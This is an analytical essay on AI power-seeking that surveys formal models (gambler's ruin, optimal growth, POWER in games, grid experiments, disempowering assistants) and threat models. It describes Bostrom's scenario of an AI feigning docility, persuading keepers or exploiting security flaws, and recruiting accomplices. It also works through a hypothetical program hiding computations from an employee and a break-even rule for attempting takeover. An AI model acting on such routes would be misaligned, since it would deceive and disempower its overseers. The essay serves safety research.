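| 4 | 10 | 14 |

If the agent has 2 bits of its own, it ends with 2 units of resources and leaves the human region untouched. If it has 3, it ends with 13 units, because 3 units are enough to extract more resources from the human region than the agent uses. An agent with 2 units is therefore harmless only until someone gives it one more. For the pi program, that extra unit might be an employee's credit card.

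The agent also has to save energy. If it has 3 bits of its own and spends the first unit flipping a bit, it can never hold 3 units at once. An agent that uses every gain immediately can stay poor even though a better plan was available.

If entering used up the 3 units instead of only requiring the agent to hold them, the agent would still gain by entering, since it would get 10 back. If entering used up 12 units, an agent with 15 could enter but would lose 2 by doing so. Entry can therefore use up enough resources to keep out rich agents as well as poor ones.

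Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out chance, and the agent always knows what its actions will lead to. The researchers acknowledge that the model is not suited to showing when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The model also treats other agents only as part of how a region responds. The researchers expect agents to trade as long as trade brings in more than taking by force, and this choice matters most when an agent is weak.

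### Skill in place of resources

In an uncertain world, an agent with few resources may lose them before it has had time to grow. The simplest model of this danger is the gambler's ruin problem, which goes back to a letter from Pascal to Fermat in 1656. In the version that Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, sets out, a gambler starts with i units and bets one unit at a time. Each bet succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The gambler stops on reaching a target of N units or on losing everything. With r = (1 − p)/p, the probability of reaching the target is

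(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ)

or i/N if p is exactly one half.

Sigman derives the formula by considering the first bet. The chance of success from i units must equal p times the chance from i + 1 units plus (1 − p) times the chance from i − 1 units. Each additional starting unit therefore improves the chance of success by r times as much as the unit before it, and adding up these improvements gives the formula. If p is greater than one half, r is less than 1, so the improvements shrink and the first unit is worth the most.

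For a target of 100 units, the chances are:

| Chance of winning each bet | Start with 1 unit | Start with 10 units | Start with 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.08% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 4% | 34% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 98% | nearly 100% |

If we think of p as the agent's skill, more skill can make up for fewer resources. An agent that starts with 1 unit and wins 60 percent of its bets has about the same chance of success as one that starts with 10 units and wins 51 percent. A more skilled agent also grows faster. An agent that gets from 10 units to 100 needs about 2,650 bets on average at p = 0.51, but only about 450 at p = 0.60.

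Even a skilled agent is vulnerable at the start. With 1 unit and p = 0.60, it fails two times in three, and about 99 percent of these failures happen before it reaches 10 units. People who want to stop such an agent have their best chance early.

If there is no target and the gambler keeps playing, the chance of eventual ruin is rⁱ when p is greater than one half. Otherwise ruin is certain. The chance that i independent gamblers with one unit each all go broke is also rⁱ. Ten independent programs with 1 unit each are therefore as likely to produce at least one lasting success as a single program with 10 units. At p = 0.60, that chance is 98 percent. Limiting each program's starting resources thus provides little safety if a company runs a great many of them.

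The model assumes that an agent loses one unit of its stock when it fails. But a single odd message might be enough to get the pi program switched off, and then a larger stock would not help. If the program had to take ten risky steps in a row, each with a 90 percent chance of success, it would get through all ten about 35 percent of the time.

### When it is best to stay small

An agent may have a path to power, enough resources for the first step and no risk to face, and still do best not to grow. Such cases occur in economic models of optimal growth, where a planner with perfect foresight owns capital that produces output and decides at each moment how much to consume and how much to invest. Skiba (1978), in *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function*, studied an economy in which returns to capital increase at first and diminish later. For example, a small workshop might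 gain little from a few extra tools, much more from its first proper machine, and little again from adding machines once it has more of them than workers.

Such an economy can have a critical stock of capital. A planner who starts above it does best to accumulate capital until the economy reaches a high and steady level, while one who starts below it does best to consume more than the economy produces and let the capital run down. The smaller stock earns too little to make saving attractive, and the range with high returns is too far away to justify giving up the consumption needed to reach it.

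Skiba suggested that such a threshold exists, and Dechert and Nishimura proved it in 1983 for a certain range of discount rates. *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2019) shows that the threshold falls as the planner becomes more patient. Economists state discount rates as percentages, with a higher rate meaning less patience, but we can convert them to γ per unit of time.

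In Akao and colleagues' numerical example, a planner accumulates capital from any stock greater than zero if γ is above about 0.999, and always runs its capital down if γ is below about 0.85. At γ = 0.95, their results imply that the threshold for accumulating is at most about 0.2 units of capital, and a planner who starts above it ends up with about 1.8. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is at most about 0.04 and the final level is about 3.5.

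The pi program would consume by using its slice of the server to calculate decimals, and invest by using it to get more computers. If the program is impatient and its slice is small, the optimal policy may be just to calculate. This supports Bostrom's remark that weak agents may not find it worthwhile to use what they have to get more. But this protection depends on impatience, because a sufficiently patient program in an economy like Akao and colleagues' example would start to accumulate from almost nothing.

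It also depends on the program having only its own resources. *A utility maximization problem with state constraint and non-concave technology* (2014) includes an informal argument that the range of increasing returns would stop mattering in the long run if capital could fall below zero. Every agent could then get enough resources to reach the range where returns are high. A loan, a gift or a stolen account would get the pi program to that range.

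Ordinary finance has thresholds of this kind. One participant in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, noted that very small sums are practically impossible to invest because anti-money-laundering rules impose high fixed costs.

### Bostrom's route from software to control

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known account of how an AI system could grow from a small beginning. In his scenario, the system starts as mere software, and its programmers do most of the work of improving it. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and its abilities grow rapidly. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be docile. If it has no internet connection, it persuades its keepers to provide one or finds a security flaw. It gets money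 legally or illegally, buys computing power and recruits people to act for it. It acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy.

Bostrom thinks an AI system could begin with very little equipment, even just an ordinary screen through which it could communicate with a human accomplice. In one scenario he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, the system works out how to design proteins, orders DNA from laboratories by email and finds one person willing to mix the vials that arrive. The result is a crude molecular machine that can build better ones. Bostrom notes that human-level skill would be enough to persuade this person, but the scenario relies on scientific ability far beyond that of people to make up for the lack of resources.

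How quickly the system reaches such an ability depends on what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. Its intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies all the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially.

Bostrom also works through a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Suppose outsiders contribute a constant effort c, which by itself would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals c, and from then on

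dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. After just under 18 months, the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives an infinite value. Bostrom points out that physical limits would break the pattern before then.

If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I, the growing difficulty cancels out the system's growing effort, and its intelligence increases by the same amount each month. Bostrom considers a fast or moderately fast rise more likely than a slow one, but he concedes that nobody knows the shape of the curve well and that a slow rise is possible.

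### How low is the threshold?

Bostrom proposes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, such as a world government or a dominant AI. The threshold is the set of abilities that would let a singleton eventually colonise a large part of the accessible universe, if it were patient, careful about risks to its existence, and faced no intelligent opposition.

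Bostrom thinks that an agent below a certain level of ability soon dies out, while one well above it almost certainly keeps growing. He thinks this threshold is very low. Humanity is above it today, and he suggests that people may already have been above it 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire. Similarly, a gambler's risk of ruin fades once he has enough money.

The condition about opposition limits what we can conclude about the pi program, because people around it could switch it off. Bostrom accepts that an agent's real power depends on how its abilities compare with those of agents with conflicting goals. He calls a sufficient lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination.

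Whether anyone gets such a lead depends largely on how quickly AI improves. Bostrom estimates that in six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, the leading country was between 1 and 60 months ahead of the next. Such gaps would be decisive if a system went from human-level ability to superintelligence in weeks, but not if the change took decades.

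In an intermediate case, growth is slow at first and then fast. Suppose two projects each need nine months to get from human-level ability to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. If one has a six-month lead, it would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover.

### Rivals, delays and diminishing returns

Before the crossover, by definition, most of a system's improvement comes from outside it. Katja Grace infers in the comments on her post that the rest of the world must then be improving about as fast, so a system can become much more capable without gaining on its competitors. She also asks why we should expect an intelligence explosion when investors, who can likewise use money to make more money, usually see steady growth. One reader replied that modern economic growth would also look explosive to a premodern society.

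The AI researcher Paul Christiano calculates in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold increase in productivity, and would produce only a modest share of world output after a 10,000-fold increase. He thinks an economically dominant firm is much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in stealing everyone else's. Another reader objected that a project would not need half of the world economy, because controlling the right small part of it, such as the main armies, might be enough.

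Christiano agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in ability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if the changes surprised the world. He also describes how a small actor could become large without producing more. If some resource suddenly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He considers this unlikely and thinks better communication would make it even less likely.

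Greater intelligence may also bring less power than Bostrom expects. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and much simpler animals. *Superintelligence 8*, the next post in the series, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asks whether it might instead resemble the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not run the world.

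One reader of Grace's earlier post cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as cases in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had been helped by smallpox and similar diseases, and by large numbers of local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI system could use allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war. The conquests therefore show that a small group can gain power quickly by drawing on other people's strength, though not that a few hundred men can overpower an empire by themselves.

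People can also change the rules once an agent becomes too successful. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, some readers worried about a trading program that might acquire a large share of the world's wealth. Another reader thought governments would close the stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant.

We can add human resistance to the gambler's ruin model. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit and wins 60 percent of its bets while it holds fewer than 20 units. Whenever it holds 20 or more, people notice and resist, so it wins only 45 percent. This resistance lowers its chance of reaching 100 units from one in three to about one in 23,000. If the agent survives the early bets, it typically stays near 20 units for a long time.

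If people begin to resist only at 40 units, the agent's chance of success is 32 percent, almost as high as with no resistance. It can then absorb enough losses to wait for an unusually long run of luck. But the wait would average more than ten million bets, which would give people plenty of time to find a stronger response.

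## When one agent's power comes at the expense of people

Alexander Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorems, imagines a universe made of two halves that cannot interact. People live in one half. They supply an AI in the other half with a utility function, and from then on nothing in either half can affect the other and no message can cross. The AI's utility function may cover both halves, as long as it adds their scores:

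U = U(AI's half) + U(human half)

The AI can change only the first term. The second is constant for the AI, so it gains nothing by hurting or controlling people.

An agent with half of the environment to itself may still be badly misaligned. If people gave it an incomplete description of what they value, it will manage its half poorly, and training may have given it a different goal altogether. The power-seeking theorems still apply, so we should expect it to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. But nobody else lives there, so nobody loses anything. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the structure of the environment.

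In the Bit Universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent with no interest in the human region burns it for energy. Turner's AI would leave the human half alone even if it cared a great deal about it, because the AI has no access to that half.

Having no access to people keeps an AI from harming them however strong it becomes, which starting weak can't guarantee. Turner's AI could come to control its half of the universe without harming anyone, because the people are in the other half. The pi program controls only a slice of a server, but other people use that server, and its text window connects it to two employees. Separation also prevents people from getting anything useful from the AI. To get answers they need a channel, and the AI can affect them through it.

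The argument assumes that the AI uses something like causal decision theory, which judges an action by the effects it causes. Turner mentions that under other decision theories, the AI might commit to making things as bad as possible for people unless the human half turned out exactly as it wanted. Since no message can pass between the halves, such a threat could work only if each side could predict the other. Turner sets this possibility aside because it is not relevant to his point about the environment.

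### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The split universe qualifies Turner's earlier catastrophic convergence conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike would do this to agents with almost any goal. A goal is aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future, does what people want.

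Turner bases the conjecture on two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain fairly good while they still control the future, because with energy, time and skill they can recover from most losses. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only if it can use that control for a goal of its own.

The conjecture has exceptions. An agent whose only optimal policy is to do nothing has an unaligned goal but harms nobody. An agent that valued human suffering for its own sake would be catastrophic for a reason other than power, and an AI that mismanaged an electrical grid might set off a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture also does not imply that unaligned goals would be safe without the incentive to seek power.

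The conjecture is about optimal policies, so it already depends on where the agent starts. If no series of messages can get the pi program a data centre, its optimal policy causes no catastrophe, even though its goal is just as unaligned as before.

Turner also expects some time to pass before conflict begins. Agents that seek power without concern for others "tend to push others down after a certain point". Before that point, a weak agent may grow without taking much from anyone, for instance by using machines that would otherwise sit idle overnight.

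### When power is rivalrous

Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Power is not rivalrous in Tarsney's example of deferential friends ordering a pizza, but each friend's power depends entirely on how the others are disposed to act. If one friend starts insisting on anchovies, the rest lose the power to have a pizza without anchovies, even though nobody has taken any money from them.

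Without such deference, an agent can be sure of getting an outcome that others oppose only if they can't prevent it, so an agent that seeks power will also try, at least to some extent, to disempower them. Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal and thinks the question is worth investigating formally.

The two employees are a little like the deferential friends. Even if they grant every request the pi program makes, they keep their power until they can no longer refuse a request and have that refusal take effect.

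Agents can also compete when their goals look the same. Turner gives the example of two agents with the same reward function, where each is rewarded only when it is the one drinking coffee, so they compete for the coffee. Two agents that each want power for themselves compete for the same reason.

### POWER in games with several players

An MDP, with its single agent, cannot represent any of this. Jacob Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner supervised, therefore extended POWER to Bayesian games. In such a game each player first receives a type, which determines its goal. All players then choose their actions independently, and each gets a reward that can depend on everyone's types and actions. A strategy tells a player what to do for each type it might have, and it may involve chance. If σ stands for the strategies of all the players, the POWER of player i is

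POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is the reward that a player of type tᵢ can expect from action aᵢ when the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. The maximum is over the player's actions and the average E is over its types. POWER is therefore the best a player could do on average given the others' strategies, whether or not it plays that way.

Stavrianos's main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, so one player's gain is always a loss for the others. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

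Suppose the pi program can secretly run extra calculations on server A or server B each night, and an employee has time to check only one of them. The program gets 1 if she checks the wrong server, and she gets 1 if she checks the right one, so their rewards always add up to 1. Each player has only one possible goal, so there are no types to average over.

| Situation | Program's POWER | Employee's POWER | Total |
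|---|---|---|---|
| Program always uses A, employee always checks A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Program uses A 70% of the time, employee checks at random | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Both choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Program has access only to A, employee always checks A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the employee catches the program every night, so the program's actual reward is 0. Its POWER is still 1 because it could escape by moving to B. Total POWER exceeds c because the program's mistake counts twice, once as something the employee can exploit and once as something the program could correct. The proof uses the same idea. Each player's POWER is at least its expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to c, so any excess comes from players who could expect more reward by acting differently.

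As the players improve, the total falls to 1. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This fits Turner's expectation that agents start to fight over resources only once they are advanced enough. The larger total in the first row does not mean the players are better off, since they still have only 1 unit of reward between them.

The program in the last row has only one place to hide, so it takes nothing from the employee even though their interests are completely opposed. Access to the second server would raise its POWER from 0 to 0.5 and, once both played well, lower hers from 1 to 0.5. Their opposed goals determine how much power she would lose if the program gained that access, but do not give the program access.

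People and AI systems will rarely have exactly opposite interests. Stavrianos treats constant-sum games as one end of a range, with games in which all players receive identical rewards at the other. He suspects that the players' total POWER in those games equals the sum of the most each could have. If the program and the employee both got 1 for choosing the same server, each would have a POWER of 1 once they had settled on A. But if both kept choosing at random, each would have only 0.5, and neither could improve on that alone. Players with a shared goal may therefore still need to coordinate to have as much power as they can.

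### A human and an AI on a grid

Most pairs of goals lie somewhere between these extremes. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes computer experiments with a human agent and an AI agent on a board of cells. At each step, both agents move to a neighbouring cell or stay where they are. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. For example, the AI might get 0.9 when it is in the centre and the human is in a corner, and 0.2 when they swap places. The researchers draw all these rewards at random between 0 and 1.

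The human learns first. For each of many reward functions, it learns the best policy while the AI merely moves at random, which stands for people living in a world without capable AI. The researchers then freeze the human's policies, and the AI learns the best response to each of them for its own reward functions. The human's POWER in a joint position s is

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

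where V_H is the value the human's frozen policy earns now that the AI is pursuing its own goal. The AI's POWER has the same form, with its own value and reward. Unlike Stavrianos's definition, the human's formula does not ask how well the human could do by responding to the other player. It measures how well old habits work in a changed world, so some of the human's losses may come from being unable to adapt.

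The smallest board is a three-by-three grid, where the two agents have 81 joint positions. When they always receive the same reward, they have the same POWER in every position. The human has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.921) than when the two are swapped (0.914). With a shared goal, the human gains more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own.

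When the rewards are independent, the human is best off in the centre with the AI in a corner. The correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, on a scale from −1 (one always rises as the other falls) to 1 (they rise and fall exactly together). Positions that are good for one agent are therefore usually bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated and they can pass through each other. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

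The conflict arises because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. Whenever the AI moves, it changes the rewards available to the human, and it moves for its own benefit. The human loses when the AI is well placed. However, the AI's POWER hardly changes with the human's position, so on this board it has little reason to put the human at a disadvantage deliberately.

The researchers also mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards in some draws and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when the rewards were identical in about one draw in five. A different way of mixing would give a different threshold. But in this world, unrelated goals were not enough to avoid conflict, and the human had to make the AI's goals at least somewhat like its own.

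### When the agents can block each other

Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells. They kept the rewards independent and compared rules that let the agents share a cell with rules that forbid it. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Discount rate γ | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

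For short-sighted agents, the ban on overlapping reduces the conflict. Agents standing next to each other each have one move fewer, so both gain POWER by keeping apart. In one side-by-side position, the ban lowers the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

For far-sighted agents, the ban makes the conflict worse. The AI has the most POWER when the human is inside a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and the AI is close enough to block the way out. The human has unusually little POWER in the same positions. Here the AI does benefit from the human's weakness, presumably because confining the human gives it more control over their joint position, which its reward depends on. As the researchers varied the discount rate, signs of this blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

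The AI needs no special resources to trap the human, since both agents move one cell at a time. Its advantage comes from learning second. It can work out the best response to everything the human will do, while the human learned its policy before there was a capable AI to take into account. The AI is therefore dominant from the outset, so the experiments show what the human loses when the AI gains, but not how a weaker AI would become dominant.

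Harris built this dominance into the setting because he expects powerful AI systems to learn much faster than people do. When a reader pointed out that this might not be true in the short term, he agreed that the setting is a useful model of the limit but not really of the transition. The pi program is still in the transition, where employees who notice an odd message from it can change their passwords or stop answering, which a human with a frozen policy cannot do.

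Harris also describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The published articles cover only a handful of the hundreds of experiments he and his collaborators ran. Early tests suggested that the results depend fairly strongly on how the AI behaves while the human is learning.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Unlike the AI on Harris's grid, which pursues its own rewards, the assistant in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tries only to help someone. The paper's grids contain walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and the assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal cell, and a new goal then appears somewhere else. The user and the bystander learn their policies while the assistant acts at random, and these policies then stay fixed while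 the assistant learns.

The assistant does not know anyone's goal. Its main objective is to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Formally, empowerment here is the mutual information between the person's actions and the later state of the world. Someone who chooses at random among four doors to four different rooms has an empowerment of two bits. If all four doors lead to the same room, the choice makes no difference and the empowerment is zero. Unlike POWER, this measure involves no rewards.

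Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In one grid, the assistant can push and pull adjacent boxes. It frees the user from a corner by pushing a box to the right, but this blocks the bystander's way out of a hallway, and the assistant never pulls the box back. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box.

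The researchers made 110 versions of this grid by moving the keys and goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box there. Across all the conditions they tested, disempowerment occurred in 27 to 96 percent of the procedurally generated grids, depending on the condition.

A weaker assistant was no safer in their example. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less, disempowered the bystander to a similar degree, and could not undo some of its mistakes. In another version, the assistant had no body on the grid but could move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more and more often as training went on, although its objective did not include the bystander.

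Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for disempowerment. It concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. If the trained assistant takes enough additional actions of this kind to outweigh the bystander's gains elsewhere, the bystander loses empowerment overall. For example, if ten additional actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 units and its other gains total no more than 2, it ends up at least 1 unit worse off. (Both the number of actions and the gains are discounted totals.) The result follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it shows that the assistant can disempower the bystander without intending harm or gaining power for itself.

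An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 grids where the original assistant had done harm, this raised the bystander's empowerment in about half and did not change it significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user. The remedy may also be hard to extend to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take.

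The harm in these grids depends on a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. Even an agent with very few resources can do damage there. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team has trouble finding anywhere to meet. The pi program could do something similar if the company let it manage the queue for a shared server and it always put one employee's jobs first.

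A bystander stuck in a hallway loses much less than people would lose if they could no longer correct an AI system. In an office, the second employee could also complain and have the queue changed, but the bystander on the grid can only follow a fixed policy. Yang and colleagues worry that many such small losses could erode people's control over their lives. Their experiments, with one assistant and one bystander at a time, do not test whether these losses add up.

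## When a weak agent does better by cooperating than by seizing control

An agent that could gain power at people's expense still has to decide whether to try. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. Let M be the value of success to the agent, F the value of failure, and S the value of not trying, which includes everything the agent gets by cooperating. On average the attempt is worth pM + (1 − p)F, so it pays when this exceeds S. Subtracting F from both sides gives p(M − F) > S − F. As long as the agent prefers success to failure, we can divide by M − F:

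p > (S − F)/(M − F)

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance, which is what the agent loses by failing divided by the difference in value between success and failure. Suppose the pi program values a data centre at 100 and being off at 0.

| Situation of the pi program | M | F | S | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has its usual slice of the server, and failure gets it wiped | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
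| The company also pays for good answers with computing time | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| It has its usual slice, and the employees shrug off a failed attempt | 100 | 9 | 10 | 1.1% |
| The company will wipe it tonight whatever it does | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the third case, a one-in-fifty chance of success is enough to justify trying to seize control. In the last case, the program should try no matter how weak it is, because it has nothing to lose.

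### Little power and little to lose

An agent with few resources usually has a lower p, since it can take fewer steps and recover from fewer setbacks. But it also has a lower S, because it gets less out of what it holds. The effect on F depends on how much the agent loses by failing. If it loses everything, an agent with few resources loses less than one with many. If it loses only some effort, F stays close to S for both.

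In the gambler's ruin model, these effects can cancel out. Suppose every unit is worth the same to the agent, so that keeping i units is worth i, reaching the target is worth 100 and ruin is worth 0. The break-even chance is then i percent.

| Starting units | Break-even chance | Chance of success, winning 49% of bets | Chance of success, winning 51% of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.08% | 4% |
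| 10 | 10% | 0.9% | 34% |
| 50 | 50% | 12% | 88% |

Starting resources change how likely an attempt to seize control is to succeed, but not whether it is worth making. An agent that wins 51 percent of its bets should play from any starting point, while one that wins 49 percent should never play.

Cooperation tips this balance toward caution, especially for the weakest agents. Suppose people give the agent benefits worth 5 units, regardless of how much it already has, and it loses them if it tries to seize control. An agent with 1 unit of its own now needs a 6 percent chance of success to justify trying, but its chance is only 4 percent, so it cooperates. An agent with 10 units needs a 15 percent chance and has a 34 percent chance, so it tries to seize control.

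### Random goals and the cost of failure

We rarely know M, F and S for a real system, but we can calculate how often the rule favours an attempt when goals are random. Tarsney suggests such calculations but leaves them to future research, so the figures below are not his. As in the hub example, success lets the agent choose the best of nine outcomes. Failure leads to one outcome and not trying leads to another. The values of all eleven outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

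Since S is uniform, the chance that it lies below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. The share of goals that favour an attempt is therefore the average of pM + (1 − p)F. M averages 0.9 and F averages 0.5, so the share is

0.9p + (1 − p)/2

At p = 0.1, this share is 54 percent. If failure is always the worst possible outcome, F is 0 and the share is 0.9p, which is 9 percent at p = 0.1. If failure leaves the agent where it would have been without trying, F equals S and the attempt is worth making whenever M is greater than S, which is true of 90 percent of goals at any chance of success.

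| Chance of success | Failure is the worst outcome | Failure is a random outcome | Failure costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 50.4% | 90% |
| 10% | 9% | 54% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 86% | 90% |

The assumption about failure matters so much because a weak agent will probably fail. At p = 0.1 it is mostly choosing between F and S, and the value of success has little effect on its choice. When F is random, half of all goals rank failure above not trying, and nearly all of those goals favour an attempt whatever success would bring. Most of the 54 percent are therefore agents that would rather fail than not try, such as one that likes being off, so we learn little from them about the attraction of power.

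The columns converge as p rises, so it matters little which one applies to a strong agent. For a weak agent, the choice depends on what people do after a failed attempt. The left column applies to the pi program if people wipe it, and the right column is approximately correct if they don't notice the attempt.

### What holds for almost any goal

Independent uniform values are a strong assumption, and Tarsney proves results under much weaker ones. His random agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utilities can come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent among all outcomes. He then asks how such an agent chooses between two positions when one offers more power in one of four senses.

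| Sense of "more power" | What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every prospect the weaker one offers, and at least one more | More likely than not (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | Every prospect the weaker one offers, with room to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | Certain (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we swap the labels on some outcomes | At least an even chance, and sometimes no better (Proposition 3) |
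| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we swap the labels | More likely than not (Proposition 4) |

To prove Proposition 2, we take the best prospect in the weaker position and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The stronger position offers this improved prospect, so every agent that isn't indifferent to everything prefers the stronger position.

Swapping labels weakens the result because it ignores which outcomes are on offer. Suppose one position gives a 1/2 chance of A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. A second position also gives C a 1/6 chance, but lets the agent choose between a 1/3 chance of A with a 1/2 chance of B, and a 1/6 chance of A with a 2/3 chance of B. The second position has more power by permuted inclusion. Yet agents that prefer A to B choose the first position, and they are as common as agents that prefer B to A, which choose the second.

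Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict the choices of random agents in general. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it can avoid the disaster for certain. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which choice is more common depends on whether agents tend to be satisfied by most outcomes or by only a few.

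These propositions compare positions the agent can simply choose, but a weak agent usually has to take a risk to reach the stronger position. Tarsney also considers this case. If the stronger position is better by interiority, every random agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. In the choice rule, Proposition 2 guarantees that M is greater than S, so the break-even chance is below 100 percent, but it could be 99.9 percent. Tarsney says the most interesting case to calculate would be an agent with a limited chance of success and a lot to lose by failing. He leaves that calculation open and says it is difficult to justify any particular distribution of goals and losses.

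The choice rule explains why the convergence thesis is most predictive for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For such an agent, M is the highest value its goal allows, so S cannot exceed it. If p is also close to 1, the agent will try unless its present prospects are already nearly perfect or the attempt itself would greatly set back its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities. Tarsney adds that an agent with very limited power might accept large risks to gain such power. Weakness therefore makes both trying and not trying less attractive, and his theorems do not establish which effect is larger.

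### Why the classic argument assumes an easy takeover

The choice rule describes an agent only if the agent meets other conditions. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sorts the requirements for dangerous power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives. The agency conditions are that the system can make plans, is driven by them, sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and considers plans for seizing power. The motivation conditions are that it cares about some result in the world, and over a long enough time to gain power and then use it. For example, a system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes gains nothing from computers it couldn't hack into until tomorrow.

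Carlsmith's incentive conditions map onto the choice rule. Satisfaction is S, and failure aversion determines F. M is roughly ambition (how much the agent values the power itself) minus inhibition (how much it dislikes what it must do to get that power). His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with 10 million dollars, but she would then have to live under a false name.

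Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, but having to lie and steal to get it lowers that to 80. Getting caught is worth 0, and her present job is worth 60. Stealing is then better than staying only if her chance of success is above 75 percent. Her chance is 50 percent, so she stays. If she disliked her job and valued it at only 30, the threshold would be 37.5 percent and she would steal.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's 2024 version of this analysis, reconstructs the classic argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in these terms. That argument assumes an AI system that can take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Because success is easy, p is near 1 and failure hardly matters. Because there are many routes, the system can find one that avoids whatever it has inhibitions about. If it has learned not to lie, it can look for a plan that doesn't count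 as lying by its own definition. The only remaining condition, that M is slightly greater than S, is very weak.

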